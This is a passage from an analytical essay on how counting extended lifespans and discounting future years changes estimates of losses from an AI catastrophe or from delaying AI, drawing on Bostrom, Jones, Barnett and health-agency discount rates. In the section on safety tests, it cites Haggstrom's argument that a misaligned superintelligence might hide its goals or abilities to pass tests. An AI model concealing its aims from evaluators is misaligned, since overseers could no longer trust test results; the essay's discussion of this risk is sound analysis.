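Suppose we count only the people who exist in both worlds when we compare two worlds. World 2 is better than World 1, because Anna gains. World 3 is better than World 2, because the total rises from 12 to 14 and the worse-off person gains. But World 1 is better than World 3, because only Anna exists in both and she has 10 in World 1 and 7 in World 3. Lewis shows that a longer series of such steps can lead to a world that is worse for everyone than the starting one.

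This is a serious problem for a view that changes whom it counts with each comparison. A near-termist estimate always counts the same people. If Anna is alive today and Ben isn't, it ranks World 2 first, World 1 second and World 3 last. But it avoids a circular ranking by giving no weight to whether Ben's welfare is 7 or 1, even in the worlds where he will certainly exist.

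## Discounting years that lie centuries ahead

More than nine-tenths of a 1,400-year life lies over a century away. A person could believe that all those years would be good and that she would enjoy them herself, yet still give them less weight because they are distant. Economists express this with a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses weight for each year of delay. At 3% a year, a benefit 100 years away counts for about 5% of the same benefit today.

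A government's discount rate usually combines several reasons for caring less about later benefits. A near-termist estimate already accounts for some of those reasons, so anyone who copies a rate from an official manual may count them twice.

### Four reasons for discounting

One reason to prefer a benefit now is that you may die before a later one arrives. Bostrom leaves this risk out of his discount rate because the mortality hazard already covers it. Another reason is that the forecast may be wrong. For instance, the treatment for ageing might never arrive, but someone who gives it only a 10% chance has already allowed for that.

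People may also be richer in the future, so an extra $100 would do less for them than it would now. This is a good reason to discount money. The remaining reason is pure time preference, or caring less about a benefit only because it comes later.

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the UK finance ministry's guidance for judging public projects, shows how much each reason contributes to its standard rate of 3.5%:

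| Part of the rate | Per year | Where it belongs in a near-termist estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | In the discount rate |
| Catastrophic risk | 1.0% | In the mortality hazard or the chance of the treatment |
| Wealth effect | 2.0% | Nowhere, if the estimate counts years instead of money |

HM Treasury discounts health effects at 1.5% a year. It leaves out the wealth effect because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as incomes rise.

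The 1% for catastrophic risk covers unpredictable events, such as natural disasters, that project appraisals normally leave out. It also includes a small premium because the benefits of most projects rise and fall with people's incomes. Reading the whole 1% as a yearly chance that everyone dies would be a mistake, since it would imply a 63% chance of that happening within a century. A near-termist estimate should instead add a separate figure for other catastrophes to the mortality hazard.

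Only the 0.5% for pure time preference is left. HM Treasury cites a 2018 review that found plausible values between 0% and 1%.

### What a long life is worth after discounting

Suppose a person has a constant mortality hazard *m* and discounts future years at a rate *ρ* (the Greek letter rho). Her chance of being alive in *t* years is e^(−*mt*), and a year that far away has a weight of e^(−*ρt*). Multiplying these gives e^(−(*m* + *ρ*)*t*), and adding up the result over all future years gives

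**discounted years = 1 ÷ (*m* + *ρ*)**

The discount rate therefore reduces the total exactly as much as an equal increase in the yearly risk of death would. The formula has the same form as the one for weakening psychological ties. With hazards of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400, it gives:

| Discount rate | Ordinary life | Long life | Factor | Increase in expected loss from a 10% chance of the long life |
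|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 1,400 | 35 | 340% |
| 0.5% | 33.3 | 175 | 5.3 | 43% |
| 1% | 28.6 | 93.3 | 3.3 | 23% |
| 1.5% | 25.0 | 63.6 | 2.5 | 15% |
| 3% | 18.2 | 32.6 | 1.8 | 8% |

The value of a life can't exceed 1/*ρ* discounted years, however low the hazard falls. At a 3% discount rate, an immortal person would have 33.3 discounted years ahead of her, and someone with a life expectancy of 1,400 years has 98% of that. At that rate it hardly matters how long medicine could keep people alive, because the estimates of 770, 1,400 and nearly 2,900 years come to 32.0, 32.6 and 32.9 discounted years.

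This ceiling also removes the problem of tiny chances of enormous lifespans. At a discount rate of 1%, a one-in-a-million chance of a billion-year life adds less than an hour, compared with 1,000 years without discounting. That result doesn't show that the rate is right, though critics of extended years may welcome it. The ceiling exists because the rate gives almost no weight to a person's life 500 years from now, even if she is certain to live that long.

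At a 3% discount rate, a 10% chance of the long life raises the expected loss from 18.2 discounted years, the figure for an ordinary life alone, to 19.6. This slightly overstates the effect, because a constant hazard of 1 in 40 implies that 22% of people alive today will die within ten years, when the real figure is about 8%. Discounting gives the next few decades the most weight, so these extra early deaths make ordinary lives look less valuable than they are. Applying the 3% rate to the average years left in each of the six age bands in the world table gives about 23 discounted years per person. The long life is then worth 1.4 times an ordinary one, and a 10% chance of it adds only about 4% to the expected loss.

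### Whether it is rational to prefer good things sooner

Bostrom uses rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5% for pure time preference alone. All three are above the range that HM Treasury cites, but that range is for society as a whole, and an individual may be more impatient about her own life. It is harder to say whether an estimate of what she loses should discount her future years at her own rate.

The philosopher Meghan Sullivan thinks it is irrational to care less about a part of your life because it is further in the future, which she calls near bias. Many people, for example, would choose a three-hour colonoscopy in eighteen months over a two-hour one today. Timmerman (2020), in *Review of Time Biases*, sets out her two main arguments. One is about how well a person's life goes:

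1. A rational person prefers that her life from now on go as well as possible.
2. A near-biased person will sometimes choose a smaller good now over a greater good later.
3. Her life from now on would go better if she chose the greater good.
4. Near bias is therefore irrational in such choices.

The other argument is that a rational person's preferences shouldn't depend on arbitrary differences, such as how far an event is from the present. Latham and colleagues, in *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, point out that the two objections are separate, since a preference could be arbitrary without ever making anyone worse off.

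Over centuries, a constant discount rate has consequences that support Sullivan. At 3%, a person should prefer six years of severe pain in 500 years to one minute of it today, even if she is certain to be alive then. At 0.5%, she should accept at most about 12 minutes of later pain to avoid the minute today.

A defender of near bias can reply that Sullivan's first argument is circular. The greater later good makes a life go better overall only if every part of the life counts equally, which a near-biased person denies. Timmerman, who finds most of Sullivan's arguments compelling, raises a similar worry about one of her arguments on past and future pain. Sullivan could defend that argument with a rule that it is always irrational to prefer less total good, but the rule would exclude time bias from the start. The defender can also deny that near bias needs a further justification, just as a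 preference for the sea over the mountains needs none.

Discounting within one life also avoids the usual complaint about fairness, because nobody else loses if a woman gives little weight to her own 500th year. The Stern Review of climate economics judged pure time preference indefensible when a policy takes wealth from future people to benefit present ones. For this reason, HM Treasury has analysts repeat their calculations without pure time preference for projects that run longer than 50 years.

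Some people defend near bias by saying that a person's ties to her later self weaken over time. Sullivan (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, rejects this defense because she thinks a person either continues to exist or doesn't. An analyst who has already reduced the value of later years for weakening ties shouldn't discount them again for the same reason.

Even if near bias is rational, people's actual impatience doesn't support a constant rate. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* describes someone who wants a cookie today rather than tomorrow but doesn't mind an extra day if she has to wait a week anyway. Bostrom calculates that a constant rate could explain his hesitant swimmer only if it were about 50% per minute, which would be absurd for almost any other decision. Both examples concern a choice between now and slightly later, but a constant 3% rate also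 requires a person to value her 401st year from now 3% less than her 400th. Hardly anyone has that preference, so the argument that near bias is permissible gives little support to using 3% for extended years.

### The rates that health agencies use

British officials discount health benefits at two different rates. HM Treasury uses 1.5%, while NICE, which advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund, currently uses 3.5% for both costs and health effects. In the formula, a 1,400-year life is worth about 1.7 times an ordinary one at NICE's rate and 2.5 times at HM Treasury's.

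*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for HM Treasury, recommends replacing the separate health rate with a standard rate of 3% for all projects. The new rate is twice the health rate, but Freeman and Groom would also convert health benefits into money and could let the value of health rise by about 2% a year. The weight of a future life-year would then fall by only about 1% a year. Applying the 3% directly to life-years would give a factor of 1.8 instead of 3.3.

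The Global Burden of Disease study used to discount future years at 3% and give less weight to years lost in youth and old age. Mathers and Stevens (2013) report in *WHO methods and data sources for global burden of disease estimates 2000-2011* that the death of a girl aged 5 to 9 counted as about 37 lost years with these adjustments and about 75 without them. Removing both raises the worldwide total for 2011 from 765 million lost years to 1,567 million.

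The main argument for discounting health benefits was that a health service would delay programmes forever if it discounted costs but not benefits. Suppose a programme costs $100 million and would save the same number of life-years whenever it started. At a 3% discount rate, delaying it for ten years cuts the cost to about $74 million in today's terms. Another ten-year delay would cut the cost again, so the service would never save anyone. This argument gives little reason to discount the years lost in an AI catastrophe, because a safety measure can't save anyone if it comes after the catastrophe.

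In 2011 the study consulted 21 philosophers, ethicists and economists about the value judgements in its method. They advised against discounting, and the study dropped it. The World Health Organization then did the same. Mathers and Stevens report the critics' view that there is no intrinsic reason to value a year of health less because it lies in the future. They also explain that the study now measures how much health people lose, not how much society values that health. The decision is therefore a good precedent for reporting undiscounted life-years, but it doesn't establish what discount rate a government should use when it sets a budget.

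### Using a rate for centuries

Agencies chose these rates for projects that last decades. Ord notes that comparisons of effects on humanity's entire future are usually extremely sensitive to pure time preference. The same is true of a single life if it is long enough. Raising the rate from 0% to 0.5% removes about a sixth of the value of an ordinary life but seven-eighths of the value of a 1,400-year one.

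One response is to lower the rate for more distant years. HM Treasury discounts health at 1.5% for the first 30 years, 1.286% from year 31 to year 75, and 1.071% from year 76 to year 125. It lowers the rate because the future values of the rate's components are uncertain.

To see why uncertainty lowers the rate, suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. The expected weight of a future year is the average of its weights at the two rates:

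| Years from now | Weight at 1% | Weight at 3% | Average weight | Single rate that gives this average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 82% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% | 21% | 1.6% |
| 500 | 0.7% | almost 0 | 0.3% | 1.1% |

The further ahead we look, the less the 3% case contributes to the average, so the single rate moves towards 1%.

This reasoning works well for uncertainty about economic growth, which is a fact about the future. It is less clearly right for pure time preference, where the doubt is about what is rational or fair. Someone who averages in the same way despite this, and gives Sullivan's zero rate a 10% chance and a 3% rate a 90% chance, gets

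**long life: (10% × 1,400) + (90% × 32.6) ≈ 169 discounted years**

**ordinary life: (10% × 40) + (90% × 18.2) ≈ 20 discounted years**

The factor is then about 8, compared with 1.8 if the 3% rate is certain. A small chance that discounting is a mistake therefore restores a good part of the value of a long life. A small chance of the treatment has the same kind of effect, and people who distrust that calculation have similar reasons to distrust this one.

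HM Treasury's declining health rates have a more practical limitation, which is that they stop at year 125. About 1,280 of the 1,400 years come after that. An analyst who used the official rates up to year 125 would still have to choose a rate for the rest:

| Rate after year 125 | Discounted years, long life | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.071%, the last official rate | 75 | 2.9 |
| 0.5% | 91 | 3.6 |
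| 0% | 326 | about 13 |

An ordinary life is worth between 25 and 26 discounted years in every row, because so few people would live past year 125 without the treatment. The official rates therefore give a fairly precise value for ordinary years, but the factor could be anywhere between about 3 and 13.

Freeman and Groom recommend setting no standard discount rate beyond about 125 years and having analysts study the effects on people's welfare directly. For projects that affect several generations, they also recommend reporting the undiscounted benefits in each period, so that people can discuss fairness separately. A near-termist estimate could likewise split a 1,400-year life into about 120 years before year 125 and 1,280 years after it, and show the weight given to each part.

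## The same years as a reason to build AI sooner

Counting extended years increases the loss from both an AI catastrophe and a delay in building AI. If aligned superintelligence would bring ageing under control, everyone who dies before it arrives loses the same 1,400 years as someone killed by the catastrophe. About 62 million people die each year, so a one-year delay could mean the loss of 87 billion life-years. That is nearly a quarter of the 372 billion ordinary years that a catastrophe would take from everyone now alive.

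The argument goes back at least to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary, he held that a person-affecting view, which here counts only what happens to people alive today, favours faster development, because those people are at risk of dying within the century and advanced technology might save them. Anyone who counts the extra years of life AI might bring when justifying spending on AI safety must also count the years people might lose if AI is delayed.

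### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's launch-or-never model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if the risk of universal death is below

**1 − (years left without AI ÷ years left if the launch succeeds)**

With 40 and 1,400 years, the limit is the 97% already mentioned. He also lets the quality of life differ, which multiplies each number of years by a weight. The limit depends heavily on what people expect a successful launch to bring:

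| What a successful launch brings | Highest risk at which launching adds expected years |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% |
| A 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 77% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 60 years, each twice as good as a year now | 67% |
| 40 years, no better than now | 0% |

The last row applies to someone who counts only ordinary remaining years. By that count, a launch can only shorten lives, so no level of risk is worth taking.

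### How long to wait

People could also launch later, once safety research has made AI less dangerous. Bostrom models this with three quantities. The yearly risk of death is *m₀* before the launch and *m₁* after a successful one, and the risk that the launch kills everyone falls at a steady rate *r*. (A fall of 5% a year makes *r* about 0.051.) It is best to launch when the risk reaches

**launch risk = (*m₀* − *m₁*) ÷ (*m₀* + *r*)**

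At that point, the next year's safety progress would save just as many long lives as the year's ordinary deaths would cost. If the risk is already lower than this, people should launch at once. Otherwise the best wait is the time the risk takes to fall that far:

**wait = ln(initial risk ÷ launch risk) ÷ *r***

Suppose the risk from launching AI starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year. If people's annual chance of dying is 1 in 40 before launch and 1 in 1,400 after a successful one, their life expectancy is highest if they launch when the risk reaches 32%, after about nine years. They could then expect about 774 years each, compared with 700 if they launched immediately.

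The waits are longest when safety progress is fairly slow but still fast enough to be worth waiting for. If the risk falls very quickly, people soon get most of the benefit of waiting, and if it hardly falls, they gain little from it. With no progress, the highest risk at which launching is worthwhile is 97%, the same limit as in the launch-or-never test.

### The death rate in the model

Bostrom uses a death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, because it gives people an average of 40 more years to live. Among 8.2 billion people, that rate would mean 205 million deaths in the first year. About 62 million people actually die each year, or 0.76% of the population.

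Because real death rates rise with age, a constant death rate can match either the average number of years people have left or the number who die soon, but not both. The launch-or-never test depends only on the average, so the 97% limit is unaffected. The timing model depends on how many people die during the wait, and the constant rate overstates the loss from delay by a factor of more than three.

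With an initial risk of 20% and Bostrom's death rate, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls by at least 9.2% a year. At the actual death rate, a fall of 2.6% a year is enough. The table shows the best waiting times for that initial risk. In the last column, the death rate rises by about 2.7% a year as people now alive grow older, which roughly matches the survival figures used earlier.

| Yearly fall in a 20% risk | Best wait, 2.5% death rate | Best wait, actual death rates |
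|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 5% | None | About 7 years |
| 10% | 8 months | About 9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | About 4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The correction matters most at progress rates of 5–10% a year, where the best choice changes from launching immediately or almost immediately to waiting most of a decade. In the earlier example of a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, the best wait grows from nine years to about 19, and the risk at launch drops from 32% to about 19%. Bostrom's qualitative conclusion still partly holds, because even the longer waits are much shorter than a lifetime. But many of his "launch asap" results depend on counting deaths that would not happen.

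### Discounting and quality of life

Pure time preference usually favours waiting, because it greatly reduces the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add but barely reduces the value of the next few decades. A better quality of life after the launch favours speed. When Bostrom combines the two, discounting can favour speed as well, because an impatient person who expects life to become much better doesn't want to wait for it.

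The next table applies his formulas to an initial risk of 20% and gives the slowest yearly progress that would justify any wait:

| Assumptions | 2.5% death rate | Actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, same quality of life | 9.2% | 2.6% |
| 3% discount rate | 6.4% | None needed |
| Life twice as good after launch | 9.4% | 2.8% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | 13.3% | 7.1% |
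| 3% discount rate, life ten times as good | 18.5% | 12.6% |

In the second row, at the actual death rate, postponing the launch is worthwhile even if AI never becomes safer, because a person who discounts at 3% would rather keep the next few years and take the gamble later. In the last two rows she has more to gain from an early launch, and again the case for waiting depends on AI becoming safer quickly.

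A better life after launch strengthens the case for launching early only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, safety progress of about 20% a year would justify waiting at the death rate Bostrom assumes, because people would still want the best chance of reaching it. He also tests the assumption that extra years lose value as a life gets longer. This lengthens the waits and lowers the risk at launch, but not dramatically.

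### Whose death rate counts

A worldwide average hides a conflict between the interests of the young and the old. Gustafsson and Kosonen use a death rate of 0.13% for Americans of about 30. At an initial risk of 20%, with no discounting, a person with that death rate gains by waiting if the risk falls by as little as 0.2% a year. An older person with a 5% chance of dying each year gains only if the risk falls by about 18% a year.

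Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch. They have less to lose if the launch fails, and some of them can't wait for better odds. Prioritarians, who give priority to the worse off, would therefore favour an earlier date than people who weigh everyone's interests equally. He thinks people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

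Giving priority to the worse off favours speed if they are the people with the fewest years left, who are mostly old, but favours waiting if they are the people who have lived the fewest years so far, who are young. Bostrom rejects the second measure, using an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a therapy that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He doubts that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less time.

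A prioritarian could also judge people by how their lives turn out instead of by their prospects before the launch. A child killed at five by a failed launch would then be among the worst-off people alive today, which is a reason for more caution. Bostrom rejects the "full cup" view but accepts that it would also make the best wait significantly longer.

### Pausing late instead of early

Safety progress may speed up once researchers can study the dangerous system itself, instead of weaker ones, and use it to help with the work. Bostrom therefore separates the time before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he treats much like superintelligence, from a deliberate pause afterwards. He assumes that after that point progress will be very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then slower as researchers run out of easier problems.

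In this version, the best pause is often a few months or a few years. It can even make sense to develop AGI faster, so that the rapid progress comes sooner and fewer people die before the launch. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the advice depends on the burst of progress, which he assumes without measurements, and on the same 2.5% death rate.

He also adds safety tests, which the system fails with a probability equal to its risk at the time. Its initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. A single pass at the start lowers the average risk to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%. With such tests, people should launch once the results look good enough instead of fixing a date in advance.

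The tests help only if dangerous systems tend to fail them. Haggstrom argues that a misaligned superintelligence might recognise its situation and hide its goals or its abilities. If so, the most dangerous system could pass as easily as a safe one, and people would learn very little from a run of good results.

### Jones's model of growth and risk

Jones reaches a similar conclusion from economics in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the working paper that became the 2024 article mentioned earlier. In his model, a planner decides whether to use an AI that would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone at the start. The yearly death rate without AI is 1%, and the planner's net discount rate is another 1%.

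How much risk is tolerable depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Economists measure this with a number that is 1 when each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, and higher when the benefit shrinks faster. Jones calculates the highest tolerable risk with and without a fall in the death rate:

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | AI only raises growth | AI also halves the death rate |
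|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At values of 2 or 3, extra consumption soon adds little benefit. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's average consumption, and in the middle row even infinite consumption could raise that figure only to seven. If people lived no longer than they do now, the planner would therefore accept a risk of only 7.1% in exchange for infinite consumption.

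Longer lives don't lose value in this way. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With a 1% discount rate, this raises the discounted years from 50 to about 67, so the added life alone justifies a risk of

**1 − (50 ÷ 66.7) ≈ 25%**

The rest of the 29% or 26.5% comes from growth. Without discounting, the doubled lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%. Jones gets limits above 90% when he lowers the net discount rate below zero. He can do that only because his planner counts future births, so a near-termist estimate can't use that result.

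The death rates in this model are also stylised. Without AI, people in the model can expect to live another 100 years, more than twice the real figure, and Jones assumes that AI halves the death rate immediately. His table shows how much a longer life would be worth but gives no evidence that AI would provide one.

Jones leaves out the option of waiting while AI becomes safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds it to a version of the model in which AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. A six-month pause cuts that yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. It makes people better off only when extra consumption keeps much of its value, and then only if they discount the future at a low rate or the pause achieves the larger cut. The gain can be as high as 3.27% of the value of the future, while some of the losses are around 0.4%. These losses come from postponed growth. Nobody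 in this version dies waiting for a treatment, so it leaves out the main cost of delay for a near-termist who counts extended years. (Houlden has also corrected the code behind his separate estimates of the best length for a pause, so the original figures for those are unreliable.)

### Barnett's case against delay

Matthew Barnett argues that the usual utilitarian case for delay fails even if future beings count. Its supporters liken AI to an asteroid. Either could destroy an enormous future, they argue, so a small cut in the risk would outweigh any delay in medical progress. Barnett replies that an asteroid would end civilisation, whereas AI systems that replaced humans might build their own, with as much happiness. Without a reason to think their future would be worse, he says, the argument for delay rests on a preference for the human species.

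That leaves the effect on people alive today. A catastrophe would kill them, but if AI were delayed, many of them would die of diseases it might have cured. Barnett therefore favours building AI quickly when the risk is fairly low, for example below 15%, and accepts that delay makes sense when the risk is very high. He compares a government that forces AI companies to pause to someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head.

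Critics reply that humans have good reason to expect a worse future from AI systems that don't share their values. Barnett thinks the uncertainty is symmetrical, since such a future could also be better. A near-termist estimate doesn't depend on who is right, because it gives no weight to a future civilisation, whether human or AI.

The surgeon comparison is also disputed. One critic distinguishes causing a death from failing to prevent one, and blames the disease when a cure comes late. The distinction matters for blame, but a near-termist estimate includes the lost years either way. A more practical weakness is that surgery endangers only the patient, while launching superintelligence endangers everyone, including people who would rather wait.

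Even on Barnett's terms, a low risk isn't enough to rule out delay. At the actual death rate, with a 15% risk and a guaranteed 1,400-year life after a successful launch, waiting is worthwhile if safety work cuts the risk by about 4% a year in relative terms. He needs to show that delay would reduce the risk by less than that.

### Killing 97% so that 3% live long

In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk in his models can stand for the expected share of people who die. One critic points out that a 97% chance that everyone dies then has the same value as the certain death of 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option horrifying. The critic adds that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because nobody would be left to have children. The same problem arises at the lower risks in the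 later models, such as the 32% in the example above.

Bostrom replies that the simple model shows only the conditions under which a launch raises life expectancy, and that he never meant it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The later models include some of what it leaves out. He also sees possible moral differences between the two bargains, since one involves deliberately killing people and the other allows a technology to develop. The killing would also leave the survivors with vastly more life than the victims, which matters to people who care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

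The second reply is only partly convincing. People who launch a system they think has a 32% chance of killing everyone are doing more than standing aside. But the objection applies beyond Bostrom. Jones also treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, while noting that many people would not. Every near-termist total of expected deaths relies on this equivalence. Someone can accept it when deciding how much to spend on protecting people and still deny that a favorable total permits anyone to put them at risk.

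### Consent and concern for others

Haggstrom mainly objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery therefore has a gap, because a surgeon asks for the patient's consent first, however good the odds.

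Bostrom responds to such complaints by saying that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In his introduction to the LessWrong version, he also warns readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that a full judgement would need to consider other important factors. Haggstrom sees this disclaimer as a way to avoid responsibility for a paper that policymakers might take literally. The disclaimer describes the models fairly, but it leaves the question of consent open. Estimates of expected years can help people decide whether to agree, but they can't replace people's agreement.

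Concern for descendants is another reason for caution. An old woman might gain from an early launch but want to wait for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more ordinary years to lose. Bostrom replies that younger people also care about parents and grandparents who may not live much longer, so the two effects may roughly cancel. If the old get priority because they are worse off, their concern for younger relatives slightly favors waiting.

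This reply works only for relatives who are already alive. Haggstrom, like many people, also cares about future generations, and unborn people have no interest in an early launch that could offset that concern. An estimate that included living people's hopes for future generations would favour a lower risk and a longer wait.

### Outcomes worse than death

A launch could also lead to centuries of servitude, the fate worse than death mentioned earlier. If those years would be as bad as the years after a good launch would be valuable, each percentage point of that risk counts as much as two points of extinction risk, because people would lose a long good life and also live a long bad one. In the launch-or-never test, a 20% chance of servitude would lower the tolerable extinction risk from 97% to about 57%.

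Critics think this could happen even if engineers made AI obedient, because the few people it obeyed might want to dominate everyone else. Others expect powerful people to be mostly selfish but willing to share great wealth when it costs them almost nothing. Either way, the chance of a successful launch has to exclude futures that people would not want to live in, or the estimate will count extra years of misery as a benefit.

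### A delay renewed forever

Another critic worries that the model could justify postponing the launch forever. If it favours a three-year wait today, people who run it again next year will still have 40 years left on average, so it might favour another three-year wait.

This doesn't happen if safety keeps improving. The formula gives a level of risk at which to launch, and each year of progress brings the risk closer to that level. In the example with a 50% risk and 5% yearly progress, people who repeated the calculation after one year would find just under eight years left instead of nine.

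The problem has a milder version, though. People alive today age during the wait, so their death rate rises and a launch becomes more urgent for them. A government that repeated the calculation every year would also include everyone born in the meantime, which would keep the average death rate low. At actual death rates, people now alive would do best to launch after about 19 years. A government that always counted whoever was alive at the time, with a death rate of 0.76%, would wait about 28. The extra nine years would benefit people who don't exist yet at the expense of those the original estimate was meant to serve.

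### An extra year or two

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower frontier AI development, asking for "an extra year or two". Whether this delay is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the risk and which losses we count.

Suppose the risk is 20% and the slowdown postpones both the danger and any treatment by the same amount. The table gives the fall in risk, in percentage points, that would repay the delay for people alive today:

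| What counts as lost | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, if AI would not have prevented ordinary ones | None | None |
| Deaths, if a successful launch would have ended ordinary ones at once | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary remaining years | None | None |
| Ordinary years and a 10% chance of 1,400 years | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A certain 1,400 years | 0.5 | 1.1 |

If only ordinary years count, the delay is worthwhile even if it makes AI no safer, because people would have another year or two before any catastrophe. The risk could rise by 0.9 percentage points over two years before waiting left them worse off. If a successful launch were certain to give everyone 1,400 years, the risk would have to fall from 20% to 18.9% over two years to justify the delay. That is a fall of under 3% of the risk each year, well below the 9% that Bostrom's death rate would require.

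A smaller starting risk makes the delay harder to justify. If the risk is 5%, a two-year delay has to remove about a fifth of it to be justified when the chance of the treatment is 10%, and just over a quarter when the treatment is certain. If the risk is 1%, even removing all of it would not justify a two-year delay in either case. People who agree on how to count extended years can therefore disagree about Amodei's request because their estimates of the risk differ.

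A slowdown would do less harm if it applied only to the most capable systems and let medical research with weaker AI continue, though it would also bring less benefit if some companies ignored it. Bostrom lists several other ways a pause could backfire. For example, development might move to secret or military projects, or faster chips might accumulate during the pause and make progress more abrupt when it ended. He thinks the safest pause is one in which a leading company uses up its own head start, because the pause would end when competitors caught up. But he estimates that such a lead is now only a few months, so a delay of a year or two would probably need cooperation between companies or governments.

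Cooperation strong enough to hold for two years might also last much longer. With the 10% and 1% chances of the treatment used earlier, people would have 58 expected years under a permanent halt, compared with about 144 if they launched AI at a 20% risk of extinction. Each 1% chance that the slowdown became permanent would therefore lose them as many expected years as half a percentage point of extinction risk. If that chance were 2%, a two-year slowdown would have to lower extinction risk by about 1.7 percentage points, instead of 0.7, to make up for the delay.

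## What the choice of count changes when causes are compared

A donor choosing between causes only needs to know how they rank. Changing how losses are counted can change that ranking when the causes save people of different ages, or when one of them improves lives without saving any.

### AI safety against malaria prevention

Malaria prevention mostly saves young children. A small child in a country with malaria has about 65 ordinary years left, while Bostrom's average person has about 40. If AI safety and malaria prevention cost the same per death averted, they are equally valuable when we count deaths. When we count ordinary years, AI safety has 40 ÷ 65, or 62%, of the value of malaria prevention.

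Both figures for remaining life are too low according to the world life table, in which the average person has 44.8 years left and a two-year-old has about 74. The ratio of the first to the second hardly changes, at 61%.

The cost of averting a death probably differs between the two causes. *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, very roughly estimates that $10,000 spent on malaria medicine prevents the deaths of two children, or $5,000 per death. The Effective Altruism Forum calculation, in which $3 billion cuts the risk of universal death by 0.1 percentage points, came to $366 per death.

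| What counts as lost | Malaria prevention | AI safety | Advantage of AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | $5,000 | $366 | 14 times |
| Ordinary remaining years | $77 | $9 | 8 times |
| Ordinary years and a 10% chance of 1,400 years | $25 | $2 | 12 times |

AI safety comes out ahead in every row. On Lewis's assumptions, which put the cost of a life-year at thousands of dollars, malaria prevention comes out ahead in every row instead. Switching from deaths to ordinary years reverses the order only if a 0.1-point cut in AI risk costs between about $25 billion and $41 billion. That range is narrow, given that nobody knows the cost to within a factor of ten. A donor who is unsure between the two causes will therefore usually learn more from better evidence on what safety spending achieves than from deciding how to count the losses.

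### Adding extended years to both sides

The last row of the table gives extended years to the child as well as to the victims of an AI catastrophe. A child saved from malaria this year may still be alive when medicine controls ageing. With a 10% chance of a 1,400-year life, the average person has 176 expected years, and the child has

**(10% × 1,400) + (90% × 65) ≈ 199**

Averting a death through AI safety is now worth 89% as much as averting one through malaria prevention, up from 62%. The child still has an advantage of 25 ordinary years, but that is small compared with the 140 years the possible treatment adds to each total.

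| Chance of a 1,400-year life | Child | Average person | Average ÷ child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65 | 40 | 62% |
| 1% | 78 | 54 | 68% |
| 3% | 105 | 81 | 77% |
| 10% | 199 | 176 | 89% |
| 50% | 733 | 720 | 98% |

A longer life extension has the same effect as a more likely one. As extended years make up more of both totals, the ratio between the totals approaches one, and the ranking approaches a ranking by deaths. Someone who counts a thousand extra years for everybody therefore ends up with nearly the same order of priorities as someone who counts only deaths, though their totals differ enormously. Discounting also moves the ratio closer to one. At 3% a year, 65 certain years are worth 28.6 discounted years and 40 are worth 23.3, a ratio of 81% even without life extension.

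Advocates can easily count the years added by life extension for one cause and not the other. Crediting AI safety with 176 years per person and malaria prevention with 65 makes AI safety look 2.7 times as valuable per death prevented, but treating both causes the same way gives a ratio of 0.89. The mistake is easy to make because people who work on malaria have no reason to discuss life extension, so their published figures leave it out.

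### When the child's chances differ

The ratio approaches the average person's chance of getting the treatment divided by the child's, so it approaches one only if they are equally likely to get it. The two chances might differ for several reasons.

A child saved from malaria still has to survive the arrival of advanced AI. If there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone soon, the expected gain from saving a child falls from 199 years to about 159. People saved by preventing the AI catastrophe don't face that risk, so their average gain is still 176 years. Per death averted, AI safety is then worth 1.1 times as much as malaria prevention. Even someone who gives life extension no chance should make this correction, because with ordinary lifespans it raises the value of AI safety from 62% to 77% of that of malaria prevention.

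Success in alignment may also make life extension more likely. Suppose, as before, that the chance of the treatment is 10% with aligned superintelligence and 1% without it, and that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in time or not at all. Leaving catastrophe aside, a child saved from malaria then has a 5.5% chance of a very long life, and her expected total is about 138 years. If alignment research has prevented a catastrophe, aligned superintelligence exists, so the chance is 10% and the average person's expected total is 176 years, or 1.3 times the child's. A permanent ban doesn't have this advantage, because it leads to a future without superintelligence.

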